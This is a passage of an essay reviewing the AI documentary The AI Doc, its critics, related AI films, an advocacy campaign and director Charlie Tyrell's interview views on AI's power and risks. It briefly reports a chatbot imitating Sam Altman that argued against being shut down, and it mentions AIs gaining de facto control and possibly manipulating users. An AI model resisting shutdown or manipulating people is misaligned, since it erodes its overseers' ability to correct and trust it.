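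The documentary also has little about artists. TheWrap, Screen Daily and Pulliam-Moore all wonder why two filmmakers have so little to say about what generative AI is doing to film. The omission is odd because Tyrell and Roher had thought hard about the question, and their team had set itself rules about using AI, but they left most of that thinking out of the film.

### The case for the film

Tallerico's review is still favourable. He thinks the film's best quality is that it tries to start a conversation instead of drawing conclusions, and asks why people aren't talking more about AI if there is even a chance of catastrophe. But he finds it overdirected in places, and wanted more on "nudify" tools and on chatbots that have told people how to kill themselves.

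Mowshowitz went further and called the film "a brilliant piece of work", about as good as it could realistically have been. He was impressed that people who disagree about nearly everything else found it fair. Verdon, the accelerationist, called it pretty balanced, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI highly recommended it. Cowen thought it was smarter than he had expected.

He praises the film as someone who already accepted its warnings, and he admits that he is not the target audience. He would have emphasized weapons and physical destruction less. He also thinks the film fails to justify its claim that giving everyone powerful AI would end in disaster, because its argument relies on people misusing the AI. He thinks the better reason is that people would have to let their AIs compete for resources and run their lives for them, which would leave the AIs effectively in charge even if nobody meant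 harm.

### Bender's objections

Unlike the film's other critics, Emily Bender appears in it. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) explain that she agreed to an interview because she thought the director wanted to make sense of the talk about AI and inform his audience. They call the film a vehicle for both "doomer" and "booster" hype, with a naive point of view and high production values. A Sundance programmer had introduced it as having "a strong sense of informational integrity", and they find it hard to imagine a less accurate description.

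Muldowney and Bender object to the choice of experts, most of whom seem to come from TIME magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. They also think the structure is misleading. Roher appears to go from the pessimists to the optimists and then to a new group who can help him choose between them, but many of the clips in this third part come from interviews the audience has already seen. He then concludes that the chief executives have all the power and goes to talk to them. Muldowney and Bender cite a Variety report that the publicity teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed with the film, and take this as a sign of how little credibility it has.

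Muldowney and Bender's most serious complaint is that Roher does no fact-checking. One speaker says AI can generate images and video "from scratch", but these systems can do so only because companies trained them on vast collections of existing pictures and video, much of which Muldowney and Bender consider stolen. Another speaker goes from saying that language models learn where full stops go to claiming that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe. They also say the film treats every product sold as AI as the same thing, and confuses these products with imaginary technology that might appear if companies could find enough computing power and data.

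The points about editing and fact-checking are sound, and the first fits Coombe's account of how he and Broadway assembled the film. The labs' approval proves less, since MIRI's staff also recommended the film, and MIRI wants to stop what the labs are doing. The word "imaginary" has also become less accurate. In June, *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc ‘AI’* mentioned in passing that AI was solving "nearly impossible math problems". A film about where AI is heading has to discuss systems that don't exist yet, though it should make clear when it is doing so.

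### *Ghost in the Machine*

Bender prefers Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, a 110-minute essay film that premiered at Sundance one day before *The AI Doc*. She is not a neutral judge, as she appears in the film and, according to *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* (Adams, 2026), attended its premiere. But the comparison is useful because both projects began after their directors had unsettling experiences with AI generators. Veatch tried out Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with a group of artists. Its racist and sexist output horrified her, and so did OpenAI's lack of interest in the problem. In *The AI Doc*, Roher tells Altman that he began after an image generator impressed and terrified him, though the filmmakers have given other accounts of the film's origin elsewhere.

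Roher went on to ask what AI would do to his child, while Veatch asked where the idea of artificial intelligence had come from and whose interests it served. She interviewed about three dozen people, including philosophers, historians and cultural critics, but left out the heads of the technology companies. Bui quotes her as saying she "wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices". Leaving them out avoids the conflict of interest that bothered TheWrap, but it also excludes statements like Altman's refusal to promise a good outcome, which carries weight because he had a strong incentive to promise one.

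The films differ most in how they use history. The speakers in *The AI Doc* mostly use the past for analogies, such as the nuclear arms race or earlier panics about new machines. Veatch opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that soon began praising Hitler. She then traces AI back through the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, to the founders of modern statistics and their connections with eugenics, the movement to improve the human race by selective breeding.

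Bui considers this Veatch's most original argument, though the essay form limits it. It helps explain why people treat intelligence as a single quantity for ranking everyone. It can't show whether a model built in 2026 is dangerous, because a bad origin is compatible with either answer. Still, Veatch's history solves Tyrell's evergreen problem better than his own film does. One critic did call *Ghost in the Machine* behind the times, but Muldowney and Bender replied that historical context stays relevant when the industry changes its marketing.

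The filmmakers seem to be on good terms. Tyrell, Roher and Kwan joined Veatch for a discussion in Sundance Institute's *Beyond the Hype*, and Roher, speaking to Bui about AI films, said "the more, the merrier".

### Other films about AI

The extinction argument had reached cinemas well before ChatGPT. Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) is about whether people can keep control of machines they increasingly depend on. Its best-known interviewee, Elon Musk, liked the film enough to pay for a weekend of free streaming. *iHuman* (2019), by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, focuses more on power and covers surveillance and political manipulation. It includes an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, who also appears in *The AI Doc*. Both directors had to persuade audiences that advanced AI was worth worrying about, whereas many of Roher's viewers had already used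 a chatbot.

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June 2026, combines a warning with a history. According to the festival programme, the 119-minute film presents the origins of AI "told by the people who built it". Holt interviewed Hassabis, engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's systems possible. He also interviewed Megan Garcia, who blames a chatbot for her teenage son's death. The history covers careers more than ideas, and includes old footage of Hassabis playing chess at nine.

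Holt's film spends almost no time on the benefits of AI. TheWrap admires this narrow approach in its review of the film (2026), having criticised Tyrell and Roher for trying to fit in every point of view. The film's title makes fun of AI. According to New York Theater's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About, at Tribeca Festival* (2026), Holt asked an AI for a catchy title and it suggested this one.

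Unlike Roher, Adam Bhala Lough could not reach Altman, who ignored his requests for months. Lough instead commissioned an imitation of Altman and made it the main character of *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. Liedtke reports that this "Sam Bot" tried to talk Lough out of shutting it down permanently, saying it wanted to survive for the greater good. The scene is memorable, but it doesn't show what Altman himself thinks.

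*The AI Doc* has access that earlier AI documentaries lacked, though they too featured alarmed insiders and predictions of extinction. Roher interviewed the heads of three competing labs in person, and the film also includes Yudkowsky, Verdon and Bender. Probably few documentaries about AI have brought together people with so little in common. Tyrell's handmade animation also sets it apart from films that illustrate AI with glowing circuits and robots.

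### The Center for Humane Technology's campaign

Harris has said he hopes the film will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change and *The Social Dilemma* did for social media. He was also a leading voice in *The Social Dilemma*. His organisation has a large part in *The AI Doc*. All three of the Center's co-founders, Harris, Raskin and Randima Fernando, are interviewees. Kwan's talks with Harris and Raskin helped start the project, and the film's conclusion is more or less Harris's narrow path.

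The Center now promotes the film and asks its supporters to share it with five people and host screenings. Its campaign page offers a discussion guide, a policy report called *The AI Roadmap* and an invitation to join the "Human Movement". The report and the movement share seven principles, three of which, on openness, legal liability and international limits, closely match the film's recommendations. Others go further, such as the demand that companies stop designing AI to mimic humans.

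Weiss-Blatt objects that the film places Harris between the two camps as if he were neutral. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, gave the Center $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who work on that risk. A QR code at the end of the film links to the movement's website.

The Center's campaign page advertises its co-founders' appearance in the film, so the connection is not hidden. A campaigner's interest also differs from that of a chief executive with a product to sell. But if viewers should know what Altman stands to gain, they should also know that the man offering the middle way runs the campaign they are about to be asked to join.

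## What Tyrell says about AI in interviews

*The AI Doc* takes its conclusion from Harris's narrow path, but Tyrell's own views are closer to Karen Hao's. "I believe in the technology, but I don't believe in the tech companies," he told Bui in March 2026, adding that he was "fully an apocaloptimist". Later that spring, he and Ted Tremper appeared on Info-Tech Research Group's podcast *Digital Disruption*, where Tyrell explained his views at more length and sounded gloomier than the word "apocaloptimist" suggests. He called himself anxious, cynical and negative by temperament. Working on the film had mostly given him better reasons for the dread he had felt in 2023, which he said was still there.

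### Wealth and power

Asked what still worried him, Tyrell began with the growing wealth gap. He said companies presented AI as a tool to help each person who used it, but its use by billions of people enriches corporations, whose owners become powerful enough to influence governments. Tyrell fears that people who already have power will get more of it, while the film's early speakers fear a machine that takes power away from everybody.

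Ground News' *Director Charlie Tyrell On Promise & Extinction-Level Threats From AI* (2026) quotes Tyrell as saying that the biggest thing he learned was how much the companies want to reach their goal and "how driven they are".

Tremper explains why customers of AI companies might not be able to leave, which would give those companies power over them. A firm that replaces its workers with AI agents is renting a service, and the provider can raise the price later, which a shop can't do after selling someone a hammer. In time the firm may have nobody left who can do the work without the service. Tremper compares this to Uber, which he says used debt to offer cheap rides until it had cornered the market. His ride to the airport went from $20 to $120. He enjoys the irony that Uber's own programmers, according to its chief technology officer, came to rely so heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code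 that they spent the company's whole 2026 budget for such tools by the end of April.

Competition makes this less likely while several labs sell similar models and people can download others for free, because a customer who dislikes one supplier can switch to another. But a firm that has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work can't rehire them as easily.

Tyrell didn't find the heads of the labs reassuring either. On the podcast that StationLM transcribed, he said they chose their words like people on trial and used "misdirections" and other tactics to control the conversation while seeming very open. He attributed some of this to media training. He gave no examples, so this is only an impression, formed over a video link. Tremper says more bluntly that the stakes are too high to trust any of them.

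### Is AI's course inevitable?

When Geoff Nielsen, the host of Info-Tech's podcast, asked Tyrell and Tremper which stories about AI they didn't believe, Tyrell picked the claim that AI's course is inevitable. He described it as a kind of predestination, in which people evolved from apes and will now evolve into machines. Tremper agreed and called it "the most insidious narrative". Still, the blurb for another podcast they appeared on in April, Cinemafile's *Episode 178* (2026), described AI as "this inevitable technology".

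Tremper said an expert on extinction risk had told him that 90% of the conversation about AI was persuasion. People who seem to have all the information announce exactly what will happen. Listeners who believe them have no reason to try to change the outcome, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

Tremper gave human cloning as a counterexample, which Tyrell took up later in the conversation. Tremper said the technology had existed for 30 or 40 years and that every country had an enormous incentive to clone super-soldiers or grow human organs, but that society had decided not to.

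The history is less impressive than that, because governments turned against cloning when it was dangerous, repellent to most voters and not much use, and no industry depended on it. In 1996, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, but she was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. Nobody has shown that they can clone a person, and trying would probably cause a great many failed pregnancies and produce some very sick children. There isn't much money in it either, and an army would have to wait about 18 years for a cloned super-soldier to grow up.

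The example refutes the predestination version of the claim, because it shows that people don't build everything they might be able to, but it doesn't show that anyone can stop a profitable technology.

In the same conversation, Tremper mentioned a better case, leaded petrol, which was profitable and already in cars all over the world when governments began to phase it out. They succeeded, but it took from the 1970s, when the United States started, until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Oil companies could also keep selling petrol without the lead. So this is good evidence that governments can remove a harmful ingredient from a profitable product, but much weaker evidence that they could halt the product itself or act quickly. Tremper said getting AI right would be "significantly easier" than getting rid of leaded petrol, but he didn't say why.

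On the podcast StationLM transcribed, Tyrell makes his own comparison, between AI and oil. He thinks AI will become part of almost everything people touch. He says people would make even slight improvements to the way fossil fuels, social media and the internet developed if they could go back, and that this will get harder with AI the longer they wait. So Tyrell accepts that AI will spread but disputes the idea that nobody can steer it. Oil suits this view much better than cloning does, but it is a less hopeful precedent, because people knew about the damage from fossil fuels for decades and did rather little about it.

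### Who should decide

Tyrell would like more than a few people to decide what AI is used for. He suggests finding a democratic way to do this in certain countries or communities first. People in different parts of the world need different things, and he thinks resources would balance out according to those needs. At present the richest get resources first, because they can buy them and pay any fines. He says people can mistake this consumption for power, and that they don't have to accept it, though refusing would take a lot of organisation.

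He also complained to POV Magazine that an AI companion he hadn't asked for had appeared in Google Docs, and that social media companies were adding AI in the same way. "It's not like people get to vote on what features are added," he said.

Tyrell doesn't explain who would vote, or what would happen if a company elsewhere went ahead anyway. A town could decide how its schools use AI but not what OpenAI trains next, and the worst dangers in the film come from decisions about what to train.

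As a more specific answer to the problem of fines, Tremper suggests that regulators impose a "latency tax" on social media companies, making their pages load a little more slowly after each violation. These companies lose money and users from even tiny delays. Tremper says some people are already talking to state attorneys general about putting this into law.

Tyrell is hopeful because he believes that most people want a happy and peaceful life and can "resist and redirect" when something threatens it. He says that in 2023 many people, including him to some degree, were wilfully ignoring AI. By 2026 he saw the general public starting to think about it. He also saw small results from groups such as the Creators Coalition on AI, where Tremper and Kwan work, although he admitted that much of this was still discussion.

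He is probably right about what most people want, but many of them also wanted social media to do less harm, and that wasn't enough to make them organise. Tremper says people did act after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and OpenAI took over the contracts. By his account, a million and a half people cancelled their paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and Altman reversed course, "at least verbally". Those customers could switch to other chatbots, but it is harder to boycott an unrequested feature in a program they need for work.

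### Will progress taper off?

Tremper warns artists against assuming that AI will never be able to do something. For three years he heard people say that it would never get hands right, produce sound or show text. Tyrell agrees that people should assume AI will be able to do everything its makers say it can. But he thinks its rise will "taper off" at some point, because its capabilities and the planet's resources are finite.

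Tyrell saw AI image generators improve rapidly while he was making the film. He told POV Magazine that in September 2023 the generators produced dreamlike or nightmarish versions of whatever people typed in. By the time the film was about to open in cinemas, the pictures were far more convincing, and mistakes such as a sixth finger had become rare.

This doesn't refute his prediction, since he gave no date. Electricity and computer chips must run short eventually if companies keep using more of them, though companies can also find ways to get more out of the same supply. But if AI levels off far above human ability, that will be too late for people worried about their jobs or about losing control.

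Scarcity might even worsen what Tyrell fears most. He says the richest get the resources first, so a shortage would hit everyone else before it hit them.

### Making art and getting a result

Tyrell apologised for sounding snobby before telling Nielsen that some uses of generative AI feel "a little low class". His example was a video in which somebody makes characters from two different franchises fight, which he thinks illustrates an idea but doesn't tell much of a story. He could make a video by turning a picture of an actor into a 3D model and prompting it to do something, but he would rather give a real actor the material and see what happens. He sees that collaboration as the creative work and the film as its result. An AI generator skips to the result, and he asked, "what's the fucking point?" He also said that he might have something that can do his work for him, "but my work is me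 doing it".

Tyrell has good reason to keep making films by hand, as he did with the animation in *The AI Doc*, but he seems to know that audiences have less reason to care. He expects the outcome to depend on what audiences want, and points out that most people already choose quick, cheap furniture and food over bespoke versions. He worries that handmade films will become something for "hoity toity people", when cinema has been accessible entertainment for a hundred years.

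Tyrell accepts some uses of generative AI. He told POV Magazine that the AI imitation of Andy Warhol's voice in *The Andy Warhol Diaries* suited its subject, because Warhol was always trying new devices, and that the series carried a disclaimer.

Tyrell also objects to how companies make these systems. They pay people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Much of this work takes place in the Global South, and Tyrell finds parts of it dystopian. He said that learning about this work and the energy AI uses can convince people to give up its convenience.

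Tremper focuses on consent and payment. He argues that musicians who sample a record choose what to take, while a generator recombines everything in its training data, most of which is stolen. Technology companies sometimes tell him they have built an ethical, or "vegan", image generator using only licensed pictures. When he asks which foundation model (the large general model it is built on) it uses, they ask him what a foundation model is. He compares them to friendly car salesmen who don't know that all the cars are stolen. He wants people in the creative industries to refuse any deal that forgives past theft.

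Tremper thinks an ethical generator is possible, though he doesn't believe anyone has made one yet. A generator whose maker paid every artist and got their permission would meet his objection but not Tyrell's main one, because a director who used it would still be skipping the part of filmmaking that Tyrell cares about.

### "Can I do this myself?"

Nielsen asked for advice on using AI responsibly, and Tyrell couldn't bring himself to recommend a tool. He said ChatGPT had been good at finding discount codes for a while, but that no longer seemed to work. Before using AI for something like tidying up an email to a colleague, he asks whether he can do it himself. He usually can, so he does, though he makes some allowance for deadlines. He doesn't want to replace his own thinking, and he believes people who rely on AI out of laziness won't get better at their work or at talking to each other.

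Tyrell is also trying to resist what he calls a culture of "over productivity". It took him most of his life to realise that his own pace wasn't wrong, and he finds that trying to keep up makes him more anxious. He told POV Magazine that technology in general is shortening both the time people get to make things and the time audiences spend thinking about them.

His rule is sensible for skills a person already has and wants to keep. It is less useful for things people can't do, such as reading a letter in a language they don't know. It also suits people who can set their own pace better than it suits an employee whose boss has doubled the workload. Tyrell partly admits this when he says people who go at their own speed may end up poor.

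Roher is more open to using AI than Tyrell. He uses it for research when he is writing, and he told Bui that people should ask how a technology will empower or replace them. He uses his money to support companies that share his values and votes for politicians who are doing something about AI. Tyrell, who is trying to use AI less, also talks about voting with his dollars and choosing one chatbot over another, but adds "if I use one".

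### Fatherhood

Interviewers kept asking Tyrell whether making the film had changed his mind. It was the first question from Killer Movie Reviews (2026). Nielsen asked whether becoming a father and learning more about AI had made him less alarmed, and Tyrell said no.

Tyrell had expected to be able to help his son because he had once been a boy himself. He could tell him, for instance, that failing a maths test at ten doesn't matter in the long run. But that sort of reassurance depends on the child's world resembling the parent's. Tyrell remembers older relatives talking about people who grew up without plumbing or electricity, but those arrived over many decades, whereas much of the change from AI has happened since his son, still a toddler, was born. "So he's going to be on his own for some of that stuff," Tyrell said, "and it sucks."

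In the film, Roher wants to know whether his child will have a future. Tyrell assumes that his son will grow up, but worries about not being much use to him. He expects to feel old and in the way by the time the boy is ten. He plans to stay informed and let his son teach him things, and he says it is "not all bad".

Nielsen suggested that parents may always have been in this position. Tyrell acknowledged that this is true to some extent, so his argument depends on the speed of the change. It also applies more to some kinds of advice than others. Tyrell may not be able to tell his son which career to choose, but his advice about the maths test will probably still be right.

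### Hao, Roher and Tremper

Karen Hao is the first person Tyrell recommends to anyone new to the subject. He considers her one of the best-informed people the team interviewed, and more rounded than those so rooted in the tech world that they might not know life outside it. He also recommends her book *Empire of AI* because it leaves room for outcomes that benefit people. Tremper also put Hao first and added Deborah Raji, whose joy in the work he finds contagious. Tyrell most wants to know who pays for all this. Outsiders are more likely to ask that question, though they make mistakes too, as Hao did with the water figure.

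Roher talks more about being frightened than Tyrell does. Engadget headlined its article *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, and Roher told Democracy Now! in October, "I'm really scared." Tyrell has had panic attacks, but he treats anxiety as his normal condition and talks more about who owns the technology. Timing may explain some of the difference. Roher spoke to Democracy Now! months after Tyrell's spring interviews, and the program mentions a number of AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film came out.

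Tremper finds more reasons for both hope and concern every day. He says his confidence that people will get AI right changes often, but he has never stopped believing that they could. He is also much more willing than Tyrell to say what people should do.

On the podcast that StationLM transcribed, Tyrell was undecided about whether AI thinks. An interviewer had asked a chatbot what it would like to ask him. The chatbot's question was whether the filmmakers had considered how an AI would feel about their film. Tyrell wondered whether this was a real thought, an attempt to manipulate him or just the right series of words.

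In that conversation and the one with Nielsen, Tyrell doesn't give odds of extinction, name a law he wants, or discuss how to give a very capable AI the right goals. This is understandable, since his main worry is who controls AI, but sharing that control more widely would help only if somebody can control it. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody yet knows how to control a superhuman AI, it would be just as dangerous even if the public had voted to build it.
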